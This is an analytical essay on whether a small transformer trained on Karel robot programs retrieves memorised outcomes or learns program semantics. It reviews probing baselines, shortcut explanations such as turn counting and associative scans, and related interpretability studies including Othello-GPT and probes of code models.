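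That limits what one can conclude from accuracy at unseen depths. The two-layer probe's 87.1% accuracy for direction at depth 5 shows that the hidden state contains enough information to work out the direction, but not how much of that work the model has done. The comparison between depths 5 and 6 doesn't show this either. Short programs are easier for the probe to interpret, so raw accuracy could be high at unseen depths even if the model contributed little there. Jin and Rinard conclude more generally that a higher raw score does not necessarily mean the language model does the task better.

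The lower corrected score on free states is consistent with recall helping the model at depths 6 to 10, but it could also arise without recall. A probe needs less help from the model to interpret one or two instructions than eight, so there is less room for an excess. The linear probe's earlier results under the adversarial semantics also showed the opposite pattern, with the largest excess at depths 2 to 5, although that baseline was flawed.

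### The bound-to-free result

For the bound-to-free test, Jin and Rinard give no numerical result in their text. They report only that the corrected score was "significantly positive" for every probe, and they describe no statistical test.

Their remarks on the other tests allow a rough ranking of the probes. The linear probe had the lowest corrected score in all four tests. The two-layer probe had the highest in two, which must be those in the table. The one-layer probe was substantially ahead only in the free-to-bound test, so in the bound-to-free test the two larger probes must have been close, with the one-layer probe level or slightly ahead. The extra layer helped when the probe was trained and tested on the same kind of state, but apparently not when it had to generalise to unseen depths.

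The sign of the corrected score is informative even without its size. If the hidden states held only a record of the instructions, a probe could learn either set of meanings from bound states and apply it equally well to free ones, so the corrected score should be about zero. Adding recalled outcomes at depths 6 to 10 would not make it positive, and a probe trained on the real meanings might come to rely on those outcomes and do worse where they were missing. The score should be positive if the model applies the rules it learned from long programs to the first few instructions as well. Even a small positive score would refute the retrieval hypothesis if it exceeds the noise.

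The result doesn't seem to depend on the details of the probe. When Jin and Rinard used their earlier settings, with a fifth as many training samples and larger batches, all four corrected scores were still positive at the end of training. The scores for training and testing on the same kind of state were slightly lower.

### What the left-right swap adds

The choice of baseline mattered more. The excess disappeared when Jin and Rinard swapped only the two turns instead of `move` and `turnLeft`. They attribute this to the mirrored paths, and argue that a positive result with one valid baseline is enough to accept the hypothesis, even if another gives a null result.

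That defence is reasonable, because a score of zero means that a language model trained in the mirror-image world would be as useful to the probe as the real one, and both models could be tracking the robot.

Still, the two swaps together support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title or its central hypothesis, that "language models are latent concept learners", might suggest. They are evidence that the hidden states reflect which instructions turn the robot and which one moves it, but they don't show whether the states also reflect which way each turn goes. The model must distinguish left from right somehow, or it could not write correct programs.

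### Seen depths are not the same as seen states

The division into bound and free states relies on Jin and Rinard's idealised assumption that the model saw every combination of starting grid and program. By the estimates given earlier, most of the longer programs never occurred in the training text. Even with a million training programs, each six-instruction program would appear with only about 64 starting grids.

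Most of the states they call bound are therefore outcomes that the model never saw. This mistake doesn't undermine the bound-to-free test, because the model saw none of the states they call free. But the bound-to-bound scores of 12 and 15 points must partly reflect generalisation to new grids and new programs, so subtracting the free-to-free scores from them would not isolate the contribution of recall.

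The paper states once, apparently by mistake, that training programs had 5 to 9 instructions. If they did, the error would be in the opposite direction, because the text would show outcomes at depth 5, which the test treats as free. But states at depth 5 make up only about 14% of the free states if all lengths from 1 to 15 are equally common.

A more serious limitation is that the free states include depths 11 to 15. If a model recalled the outcome of the first ten instructions and then stopped updating it, the robot's direction would still be right after the eleventh instruction 60% of the time. Recall alone could therefore produce a positive score on free states.

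Two calculations make this unlikely. First, if all lengths are equally common, depths 11 to 15 supply about 19% of the free states. To produce the whole free-to-free score, those states would need an average excess of about 21 points with the one-layer probe and 37 with the two-layer probe, far more than either probe achieved on bound states. Second, a model could rarely recall the outcome of ten instructions if the text included only about 2% of such programs. The first calculation can't be repeated for the bound-to-free test without that test's score, so a separate result for depths 1 to 5 would make the test much more convincing.

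## Could the model be retrieving something looser than a whole program?

So far, recalling a state has meant recalling the outcome of the exact instructions that led to it. Jin and Rinard are right that this is impossible for the first five states of any trace. But a model could instead recall a different program from its training data that has the same result, or one that only resembles the program it is writing. It could also piece an answer together from the effects of a few instructions at a time.

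### Longer programs with the same result

The pair `turnLeft turnRight` leaves the robot as it was. Adding it twice to `turnRight move` gives a program of six instructions:

`turnRight move turnLeft turnRight turnLeft turnRight`

On any grid, this ends in the same state as `turnRight move`. The training text covers nearly all six-instruction programs, so it almost certainly includes this one. The same padding extends any sequence of two or four instructions to six, and any sequence of one, three or five to seven. So the only thing new to the model is the pairing of that state with the two instructions `turnRight move`.

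Such programs are common. When nothing is in the way, 637 of the 15,625 possible six-instruction programs change the robot's position and direction as `turnRight move` does, by a count that is not in the paper. Nearly all of them move the robot once and fill the other steps with turns that cancel out or with marker instructions. If the text contains 100,000 six-instruction programs, about 4,100 of them have this effect.

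These stored outcomes help only if the model can pick them out from the other 96,000. Token overlap is a poor guide, because changing the last instruction of the padded program from `turnRight` to `turnLeft` would leave the robot facing the opposite way. To choose correctly, the model has to encode that `turnLeft turnRight` cancels out and `turnLeft turnLeft` does not.

Knowing which instruction sequences are interchangeable is already knowledge of semantics. It resembles what Merrill and colleagues call emulation, which requires only knowing which expressions are equal. Even if a model learned this without learning what any instruction does, for example because similar specifications come before interchangeable sequences, it would still be applying a learned regularity to a sequence whose outcome it never saw. That contradicts the retrieval hypothesis, under which recall accounts for everything.

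### Retrieval by similarity

Perhaps the model doesn't need an equivalent program, only a similar one. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a language model that does this openly, by searching its own training text:

1. They ran a trained model over the training text once and stored its hidden state at each position, together with the token that came next.
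2. Given new text, their system computes the hidden state and finds the 1,024 stored states closest to it.
3. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, and the weight of its vote falls exponentially with distance.
4. The system blends the votes with the model's own prediction. On Wikipedia text, giving the votes a weight of one quarter worked best.

Without any further training, this lowered perplexity on new Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12. Most of the benefit came from comparing hidden states. When Khandelwal and colleagues instead blended in a model that matches only the most recent words, perplexity on the validation text fell by about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the search by hidden state.

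They also trained a model until it predicted its training text perfectly, to test whether storing the text in the parameters could replace the search. Blending that model with the original improved perplexity by only 0.1. They conjecture that memorising the text made the model's hidden states generalise less well.

Such a search would be an odd way to explain the Karel results. The store would hold next instructions, because a program's intermediate states don't appear in the text. But a probe reads the hidden state, which the system uses to search the store. If two hidden states are close because the robot is in the same situation and needs the same next instruction, they already reflect the program state before any search takes place. The measure of similarity then contains the semantics that retrieval was supposed to make unnecessary.

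A cruder measure avoids this problem but gives wrong answers. `turnRight move turnLeft` and `turnRight move turnRight` differ by one token, yet they leave the robot facing opposite directions.

A retrieval explanation is testable only if it fixes its measure of similarity in advance, without reference to program states. The measure could be the number of tokens in which two programs differ, for instance, or the number of instructions they share at the start. If two programs counted as similar whenever they led to the same state, every correct answer would count as retrieval of a similar case, and no experiment could show otherwise.

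### The claim that every trained network retrieves

A more sweeping argument says that nothing else is possible. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compares neural networks with a method that stores training examples and predicts by comparing each new input x with all of them:

y = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b

Here K measures the similarity between x and the stored example x_i, a_i is the weight of that example, and b is a constant. Domingos shows how a network's output can also be written in terms of its training examples, even though the network keeps only its parameters after training.

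Gradient descent trains a network in many small steps, each of which changes the parameters w so as to reduce the error on the training examples. A change made for x_i also shifts the output for x, and by more if the two outputs respond to the parameters in the same way. The dot product of their gradients measures this. Adding it up over the whole of training gives what Domingos calls the path kernel:

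K(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇_w y(x) · ∇_w y(x_i) dt

The trained network's output is then its initial output plus a contribution from every training example, weighted by that example's similarity to the input. Domingos concludes that the parameters are in effect a superposition of the training examples, and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. He wrote before the Karel experiments, but if he is right, a probe of the Karel model's hidden states could find only stored examples.

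The resemblance to a kernel machine is looser than the title suggests. In an ordinary kernel machine the weights are fixed, whereas in the theorem a_i and b depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that the derivation gives an exact kernel machine only for the network's rate of change at each moment of training. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) makes the related criticism that a kernel Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 treats its two inputs differently and so is not a true kernel. It adds that even an exact kernel of this type need not be unique, which makes it hard to treat the kernel as a record of the examples a model used.

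The proof also assumes extremely small steps. Courtois and colleagues extend it to steps of ordinary size, adding an error term that grows with the squares of the step sizes. Domingos covers training on random subsets of the data but leaves further variants of gradient descent as an open problem. Jin and Rinard trained their model with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step for each parameter separately.

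Even an exact theorem would not settle the dispute over Karel. Take a model with one parameter, y = wx, that starts at w = 0 and trains on the single example 3 → 6. It learns w = 2, so it answers 200 when given 100. For a linear model, similarity is just the product of the two inputs, so the same answer is also a weighted comparison with the stored example:

(2/3) × (100 × 3) = 200

The model has retrieved its one example and has also applied the doubling rule to a number far outside its training data. The theorem would also hold for a network that failed on 100, so we can't use it to tell whether a model has learned a rule.

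We need experiments to find out how far a network can generalise beyond its training examples. Courtois and colleagues found that networks interpolated perfectly on the simplest tasks, but that a network trained to recover a shape from its boundary could not handle samples too different from those in training.

### Removing the neighbours

One way to test whether a model depends on similar examples is to remove them from its training data. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They used all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, about 10,000 problems. When they chose the test problems at random and trained the model on the rest, it got every test problem right. When they held back a square block of 441 problems centred on 50 + 50, accuracy dropped sharply inside the block, although more than 95% of all the problems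 remained in training.

The same thing happened on four other tasks, and when the model wrote out its intermediate steps. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on nearby cases and had not learned how to add.

Leaving short programs out of the Karel text also created a gap, but thousands of longer programs with the same results stayed in. A closer counterpart would remove every program that leaves the robot one square to the right of its start and facing right, then check whether probes still recover that state after `turnRight move`. A model with a rule for each instruction should hardly be affected, because it could still learn what `turnRight` and `move` do from the many other combinations in the remaining programs. Jin and Rinard did not run this experiment, and the results for addition are a reason not to assume how it would turn out.

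### Stored fragments

A model could store short pieces of programs, which falls between retrieving whole programs and having a rule for each instruction. Hu and colleagues attribute a similar view to Dziri and colleagues (2023), who argue that language models solve multi-step problems by matching parts of computations they saw in training. A Karel model might store the fact that `turnRight move` takes the robot one square to its right, and chain this with other stored pieces.

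The training text never shows the effect of `turnRight move` on its own, but a model could estimate it by averaging. About 4,000 of the six-instruction training programs begin with these two instructions, followed by four random ones. According to the formula given earlier for random turns, those four leave the robot's direction unchanged 32% of the time, turn it left or right 25% of the time each, and reverse it 19% of the time. So the most common final direction among these programs is the correct direction after `turnRight move`.

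The same method works for every sequence of one to five instructions. Each five-instruction sequence begins about 32 of the six-instruction programs, and about 60% of those end in the right direction. There are only 3,905 sequences of one to five instructions, so a model could build a table of their typical effects without working out what any single instruction does.

This explanation fits the test results better than the others, though it rests on arithmetic and not on any published claim about Karel. The table would give good accuracy at unseen depths, and higher accuracy for the real semantics than for the alternative, because its averages follow the real meanings. Its coverage would also drop at roughly the depth where accuracy does. By the earlier estimates, practically every seven-instruction sequence begins or makes up some training program, but only about 54% of eight-instruction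 sequences do, and the two-layer probe's accuracy for direction falls most steeply between depths 7 and 8. This match is only suggestive, because the fall has other possible causes, such as the difficulty of the specifications that lead to long programs.

If the model used such a table, the retrieval hypothesis as Jin and Rinard state it would still be false. No training example contains the answer for `turnRight move`, and an average over thousands of programs is a learned regularity. But the model would have learned much less than the semantics of five instructions.

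Hu and colleagues offer a way to distinguish rules from retrieval. They note that rules also need some memory, since adding 42 and 57 digit by digit requires knowing that 2 + 7 is 9. They call such memorised facts unit rules, and they count a model as rule-based if it needs only a finite set of them, which a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. A model with one rule for each Karel instruction qualifies, but a table of all 12.2 million programs of up to ten instructions doesn't, because the training text covers only a fraction of them. The table of 3,905 short sequences also qualifies, which makes it an awkward case for this test.

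The difference is therefore one of degree. A model that stores the effects of all 25 pairs of instructions still has to apply each effect to the state left by the previous pair, which is a way of running the program two instructions at a time. A model that looks up the effect of all five instructions at once does not run the program in steps.

Removing fragments from the training text would distinguish between these possibilities. If no training program contained `turnRight move turnLeft`, a model that stored three-instruction pieces would not have that piece, while a model that learned a rule for each instruction would work as before. Excluding the programs that contain this fragment would remove only about 3% of the six-instruction programs and a somewhat larger share of the longer ones.

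A test using obstacles would need no retraining. A table of typical effects would list `move` as taking the robot forward, which is wrong whenever something blocks it. We can't tell from the published averages whether the model does better than such a table. If a quarter of moves fail, as estimated earlier, a table that ignored obstacles would give the right position about 77% of the time at depth 5, and the two-layer probe is right 74.9% of the time. Jin and Rinard could look separately at traces in which something blocked the robot during the first five instructions. If the probes usually recover the right position there, the model must be taking the particular grid into account, unless the probes do so themselves.

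### Programs shorter than any in the training text

The programs the model writes provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. On specifications made from programs of 6 to 10 instructions, the model's programs were shorter on average than the originals and became more accurate over the second half of training. A correct program of six instructions could have appeared in training, but one with fewer than six cannot be a copy of any complete training program.

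Jin and Rinard argue that writing shorter programs takes some semantic knowledge. Anyone can lengthen a program by adding a pair of turns that cancel out, but shortening one means knowing what can go. In their 2023 version they describe a program by the model that was two instructions shorter than the original, and they prove the two equivalent in three steps. The same steps work on this made-up example:

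1. In `turnLeft putMarker turnRight turnRight move turnLeft move`, swapping the first two instructions changes nothing, which gives `putMarker turnLeft turnRight turnRight move turnLeft move`.
2. `turnLeft turnRight` has no effect, so removing it leaves `putMarker turnRight move turnLeft move`.
3. If nothing is in the way, this is equivalent to `putMarker move turnRight move turnLeft`.

However, the model did not have to reason like this, because it was given only the grids, without the original program, and had to find some program that fits them. A short answer therefore shows that it can connect a change in the grids with instructions that produce it, but does not show that it can simplify code.

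Jin and Rinard partly attribute the shorter programs to greedy decoding, which can explain some of the shortening, but only down to six instructions. No training program ends before its sixth instruction, so a model that perfectly reproduced the statistics of the text would never stop earlier, whatever the decoding method. A model that correctly stops after three instructions must depart from those statistics, and the obvious explanation is that it stops because the robot has reached its target.

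It would therefore help to know how many of the correct programs have fewer than six instructions, which the average doesn't show. If the originals are 6 to 10 instructions long in equal numbers, they average eight, and the model's programs could average less than that even if none had fewer than six. Even a large number of programs that short would only rule out that the model copied whole programs, since it could also assemble them from stored fragments.

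### A lookup model as a control

Jin and Rinard compare one set of hidden states under different meanings of the instructions. They don't compare the model with a system that can only look things up, although this would test most of the replies above directly. Such a control could work as follows:

1. For each point in a trace, search the training text by a rule fixed in advance, such as finding the programs that share the most instructions at the start.
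2. Average the outcomes of those programs, for example how far the robot turned and moved, and write the result as a list of numbers.
3. Train the same three kinds of probe on these lists, with the same program states as labels, and repeat this for the alternative semantics.
4. Compare the scores with those from the language model, separately for each depth and feature.

The lists would have to leave out the instructions, because the probes could learn to interpret them. The trained model's hidden states couldn't serve as the measure of similarity either, because the question is whether they already contain the semantics.

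A lookup model that averages outcomes would probably do very well on direction, and might beat the language model's 87.1% at depth 5. The comparison would be more informative for the obstacle feature, and for position when something has blocked the robot, because both depend on the particular grid. If the language model's hidden states gave clearly better results in these cases at unseen depths, looking up average outcomes could not explain them. If the lookup model did just as well, accuracy at those depths would not be evidence that the language model does anything more.

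## Is reaching the right unseen state the same as executing the program?

A model may reach the right state without either retrieving it or executing the program. Executing a program means computing each state from the one before it, while a shortcut finds the right state in some other way. A shortcut that works at unseen depths would still refute the retrieval hypothesis, but it would show less understanding of the program than execution would.

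### Counting the turns

Karel's direction has a very simple shortcut. If the four directions are numbered 0 to 3 clockwise from north, then

direction = start + right turns − left turns (mod 4).

A robot that starts facing east (1) and makes three right turns and one left turn ends up facing west (1 + 3 − 1 = 3). The order of the turns doesn't matter, nor do the instructions between them. A model could get the direction right at any depth by counting the right-turn and left-turn tokens.

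Leaving short programs out of the training text doesn't stop a model that counts turns, because every combination of turns that fits into five instructions also occurs in longer training programs, whose final grids show the result. A lookup table, by contrast, would need an entry for each missing program.

Counting would also explain why the two-layer probe's accuracy for direction hardly changes between depths 1 and 5. Step-by-step execution could explain it too, but only if the model executes turns almost perfectly. Otherwise, errors would compound and accuracy should fall with depth.

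### Adding up the moves

Position is harder because it depends on order. `turnRight move` and `move turnRight` contain the same tokens but take the robot to different squares. On an open grid, a model can still use a two-stage shortcut, finding the direction of each `move` by counting the turns before it and then adding up the moves. If the robot starts facing east, the three moves in `move turnRight move putMarker turnLeft move` go east, south and east, so it ends up two squares east and one south. The direction of the last move doesn't depend on where the earlier ones took the robot.

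A proof in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar stack of networks. Each block of layers tracks one component of the state, and a lookup table turns that block's running result into the input for the next block.

Obstacles make this shortcut unreliable, because whether something blocks a `move` depends on where the robot is, which depends on whether anything blocked it earlier. Jin and Rinard say the fall in position accuracy with depth is consistent with execution, but a rule that ignored obstacles would also get less accurate with depth. The earlier estimate that such a rule would be 77% accurate at depth 5 assumes a 5% chance of error at each step, which gives an accuracy of 0.95^n at depth n. The table applies this formula to the other depths and compares the results with the two-layer probe's accuracy, in per cent.

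| Depth | Rule that ignores obstacles | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 90 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 86 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 77 | 74.9 |
| 6 | 74 | 73.6 |
| 7 | 70 | 68.2 |
| 8 | 66 | 62.9 |

The match is rough, and the probe has other sources of error, such as having to predict the next instruction. Still, the decline is poor evidence for execution if a rule that ignores obstacles declines at a similar rate.

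To execute `move`, a model needs information about whether the square ahead is free, but even the two-layer probe's results for obstacles may be only a few points better than guessing. The hidden states could still contain this information in a form that the probes don't detect.

The model's success at writing programs doesn't settle the question either. If a program contains only one `move`, the model can infer its direction from any grid where the robot moved, and the program it writes will then also leave the robot in place on the grids where the original was blocked. About 70% of the test programs contain at most one `move`, on the usual assumption that all instructions are equally common. The model solves 92.4% of the specifications, so it must also solve many with two or more `move` instructions, but some of those don't require it to track obstacles either.

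### Which shortcuts do transformers learn?

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied systems with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. Karel on a particular grid is such a system. They define a shortcut as a solution in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps, and they prove that a transformer can always implement one whose number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps.

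Some systems need even fewer layers. For a switch that is either on or off, one layer is enough, because it can add up the inputs and check whether the sum is odd. Karel's turns work the same way, except that the layer needs the remainder after dividing by 4 instead of 2. Liu and colleagues also prove that two layers are enough for a robot on a line with a wall at each end, however long the line is. Their solution detects when the robot was last at a wall, and they found attention patterns in trained models that do this. So blocked moves don't always force a model to execute a program. But the theorem doesn't cover Karel's grid, which has two dimensions and obstacles in different places each time.

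To find out whether training produces shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on 19 systems, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The models saw at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of those possible, so they could not have succeeded by memorising whole sequences. For every system, the best of 20 training runs gave the right states more than 99% of the time on new sequences. But accuracy dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. For the on-off switch, it also dropped when the sequence contained a number of switches that was rare in training. A recurrent network, which processes inputs one at a time, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

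These results support shortcuts over both retrieval and execution as the explanation, and they suggest a test for Karel. Eight right turns leave the robot facing the way it started, but only about six of the 500,000 training programs should have a net count of eight right turns. A model that adds up the turns before working out the direction might fail on such programs, while one that updates the direction after each turn should not.

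Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked more closely at what happens between the layers. Their task resembles a shell game, in which a model has to say where each of three or five objects is after a series of rearrangements. They trained models on about 900,000 sequences of 100 rearrangements and compared them with several possible methods:

- In step-by-step execution, each layer applies one more rearrangement to the previous state.
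- In an associative scan, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then combines the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on.
- In a variant of the scan, the model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which doesn't depend on their order, and then uses a scan for the rest.

For Karel, a scan of `turnRight move turnLeft move` would reduce `turnRight move` to "one square right, now facing right" and `turnLeft move` to "one square left, now facing left". Joining them gives one square right and one forward, facing the original direction. Unlike a table of stored fragments, a scan can compute these combined effects from the individual instructions.

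If a model executes step by step, a probe should be able to read one more state at each layer, whereas in a scan the number of readable states should roughly double with each layer. Li and colleagues also replaced some of the hidden states for one sequence with those from another that began differently, to see which ones affected the answer. They found evidence of both kinds of scan but not of step-by-step execution. They caution that a model using one of these methods must show the matching pattern, but that the pattern alone does not prove the model uses that method.

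In a scan, the state after four instructions comes from joining two pairs of instructions, not from updating the state after three. A model that works this way still has the correct state at every token, so a probe could recover the entire trace. The Karel probes would have worked on such a model too, so their success does not show that the Karel model computes each state from the one before.

These findings may not apply to Karel. Executing 100 rearrangements step by step would take about 100 layers, far more than Li and colleagues' models have, whereas Karel programs in the training text have at most ten instructions. Li and colleagues also trained their models to output the correct state after every rearrangement, but the Karel text omits the intermediate states. Some of their models learned different methods when only the order of the training data changed, so a second Karel model might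 not work the same way as the first.

Probing each layer separately would help show which method the Karel model uses. Jin and Rinard's published probes cannot show this because they use hidden states averaged over all layers.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, points out that the game has far too many possible sequences to memorise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model still predicts legal moves in sequences it has never seen. Retrieval of whole games is therefore not a plausible explanation for its predictions.

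Probes can read the board from the model's hidden states, but how easily they do so depends on how the squares are labelled. Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong more than 20% of the time, while more flexible probes had error rates as low as 1.7% to 4.6%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes were then more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that whether a move is legal depends on which player owns each disc, not on its colour, and reports that a linear probe works even with a one-layer model.

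Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They used an unsupervised method to match hidden states to the board with up to 99% accuracy, which makes it less likely that a probe had simply learned the board from labelled examples.

Changing the labels might also help with Karel. Each specification has five grids, usually with different starting directions, but the robot's net turn since the start is the same on all of them. A model could store that one number instead of five directions. To recover each direction, a probe would then have to combine the net turn with the starting direction, which a linear probe would struggle to do but a more flexible probe could. This is a conjecture, but it fits the large gap between the two probes' results for direction. Training a linear probe to predict the net turn would test it.

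*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that Othello-GPT relies on heuristics, although its accuracy might suggest that it applies the rules of the game one move at a time. One heuristic in the model's early layers treats B4, C4 and D4 as probably the opponent's if someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

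The report also found 610 neurons that each detect, with very few misses or false alarms, a set of patterns making a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the eight layers covered about three quarters of all 1,036 such patterns. The report's best guess is that the model uses a collection of independent local rules, but it does not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm.

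*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search by training decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board. Short rules explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern. For squares away from the centre, this almost eliminated the model's probability for the move in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made it legal, but in only 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the model's predictions, but because the probability usually did not fall that far, Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also contribute.

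These findings are evidence that the model uses shortcuts, but local rules may differ less from an algorithm than they seem to. One commenter on the 2024 report points out that a program for checking legal moves also runs many local checks in sequence, which would look unrelated if they ran at the same time. Another notes that a transformer can't compute the next board from its finished board for the previous move, because that board is only ready in a late layer and the new calculation has to start in an early one. A transformer may therefore have to work from partly finished boards, which would make rules that are usually right a reasonable solution.

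### A heuristic underneath a systematic method

A model can use a shortcut on some inputs and work through others step by step. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs such as `a=7`, `b=a`, `c=b`, followed by a request for the value of `c`. Each program had 17 lines, including other chains of assignments as distractors, and the answer was up to four assignments away.

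The model's accuracy improved in three phases. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Then it learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains often start near the top. Finally it learned to follow the chains and answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain of assignments and copied the resulting hidden states into the original run, one place at a time. If the model answered with the new number, that place carried the answer. When the answer wasn't on the first line, the number passed from one assignment to the next in successive layers. This is the closest of these results to execution, although the model seems to track only what it needs for the answer rather than the complete program state.

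However, when the answer was on the first line, the model still used the earlier heuristic, and copying hidden states at that point changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout the rest of training. The model used the systematic method only when the heuristic would have failed.

An average over all programs would not show which ones were solved by the heuristic and which by the systematic method. To isolate the systematic method, Wu and colleagues had to look separately at programs the heuristic could not solve. The obstacle test suggested earlier would do the same for Karel by using only traces in which something blocks the robot early on.

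### Does the model use the states that a probe can read?

Most of the Karel evidence so far concerns what information a probe can recover from the model. Rinard acknowledged that the experiments were not designed to test whether the model uses that information. The model might compute the robot's direction and then choose its next instruction without using it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by editing that state and letting the model continue. In Othello-GPT, they can take an empty square and shift the hidden state in the direction that a probe reads as "mine". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes how the predicted moves then become consistent with the edited board, even though the list of moves in the text stays the same. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board it represents, because a model that looked up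 its answer from the list of moves should give the same predictions after the edit. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping the part of the hidden state that encodes a number between programs. These swaps had the expected effect 92.17% of the time, and swaps of variable names did so 87.08% of the time.

A state can also be readable where it has no effect. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small transformer with six extra positions for internal calculation before it answers. Its task was to multiply two numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by a third number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. The intermediate result was readable at all six positions.

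Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong second number and restored the correct hidden state at one position at a time. At the marker just before the six positions, this could repair every answer, and at the first two positions it repaired most of them. At the later positions it repaired none, although a probe could still read the intermediate result there. (A separate test, in which they blocked the model's access to all but one position, suggests that the first four can each pass the result on.)

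The model also stopped representing every step as the problems got longer. With two or three steps, all the intermediate results were readable, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were. Liang and Pan attribute this to the information lost at each step. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves so few possible remainders after division by 50 that most of the earlier results no longer matter. When they replaced 50 with a prime number, so that hardly any information was lost, accuracy fell and the signs of step-by-step calculation weakened or vanished. So a model may calculate in steps on short problems and take a partial shortcut on longer ones.

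Jin and Rinard call their comparison with alternative semantics an intervention, but unlike the edits to Othello-GPT, it does not change the model's hidden states.

An edit of the Karel model might work as follows:

1. Choose a specification that requires the robot to turn right and then move, starting out facing north.
2. Let the model write `turnRight`, after which the robot faces east.
3. Edit the hidden state so that a probe reads "north" instead, without changing the text.
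4. Look at the next instruction. A model that uses the represented direction should write `turnRight` again. A model that ignores it should go on to `move`.

The edit would need a probe trained on a single layer, because an average over all layers doesn't correspond to any one place in the model. It would also need a control, such as an equally large change in a random direction, to show that the model isn't just reacting to damage. If the edit didn't change the model's next instruction, the result would be harder to interpret, since later layers could recompute the facing direction from the `turnRight` still in the text.

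A successful edit would show that the model uses the robot's direction to write its program, but not how it worked out the direction. A model that counts turns would respond the same way as one that executes them. Editing the position would reveal more if the new square had an obstacle in front of it. A model that executes `move` should then steer around the obstacle, while a model that only adds up moves should try to go straight through.

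## Do models trained on real code retrieve or generalise?

Jin and Rinard could exclude recall at depths 1 to 5 because they had generated the training text and knew that no program in it ended at those depths. Nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the public web, because developers rarely publish their training data and the published corpora are enormous. According to Maveli and colleagues, the open corpus Dolma contains 411 billion tokens of code, about 100,000 times the number of instructions in the Karel text.

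Searching such a corpus for a particular program also would not show whether the model retrieves or generalises. A match would show only that the model could have learned the program from the corpus. Without a match, the corpus could still contain an equivalent program with other variable names or in another language. One can check whether two Karel programs without loops always give the same result, but no general method can do this for a language like Python.

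Web text also contains intermediate states, which the Karel text did not. Tutorials print the value of a variable after each pass through a loop, programmers paste debugging logs into forum posts, and unit tests contain the results of small functions. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) point out in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* that developers also train some models on execution traces and on feedback from compilers and tests. When a probe reads an intermediate state from such a model, that state may have appeared in the model's training data.

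### What probes find in larger models

None of the following four studies set out to test retrieval. Silva and colleagues probed the models behind coding agents, systems that let a language model read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) probed for the answers of short Python programs, and *CODERL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) probed for the values of variables. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) compared hidden states for different versions of the same code.

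| Study | Models | Labels or comparison | Main result | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Laguna-XS.2 | Whether the program parses, passes its tests, fails fewer tests than at the start, or breaks a working test | AUC up to 0.84 | Shuffled labels (AUC 0.50); separate tasks for training and testing |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | The program's answer, a single digit | 80.1% accuracy on average at the best layer | Separate programs for training and testing |
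| Jiang and colleagues | Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Final values of numerical variables | Lowest error after training on execution | Comparison of the three versions |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Similarity of hidden states for renamed or translated code | High similarity in the middle layers | Renamed code had to pass the original tests |

(AUC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.)

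Silva and colleagues studied agents working on 1,231 real software repairs from two benchmarks, in 22,714 runs with a median of 52 steps. On SWE-Bench-Verified, the probe for whether the program passed its tests reached an AUC of 0.83 with Qwen3.6 and 0.73 with Laguna. The probes for full and partial correctness also worked on the benchmark they had not been trained on, with an AUC only 0.04 to 0.09 lower.

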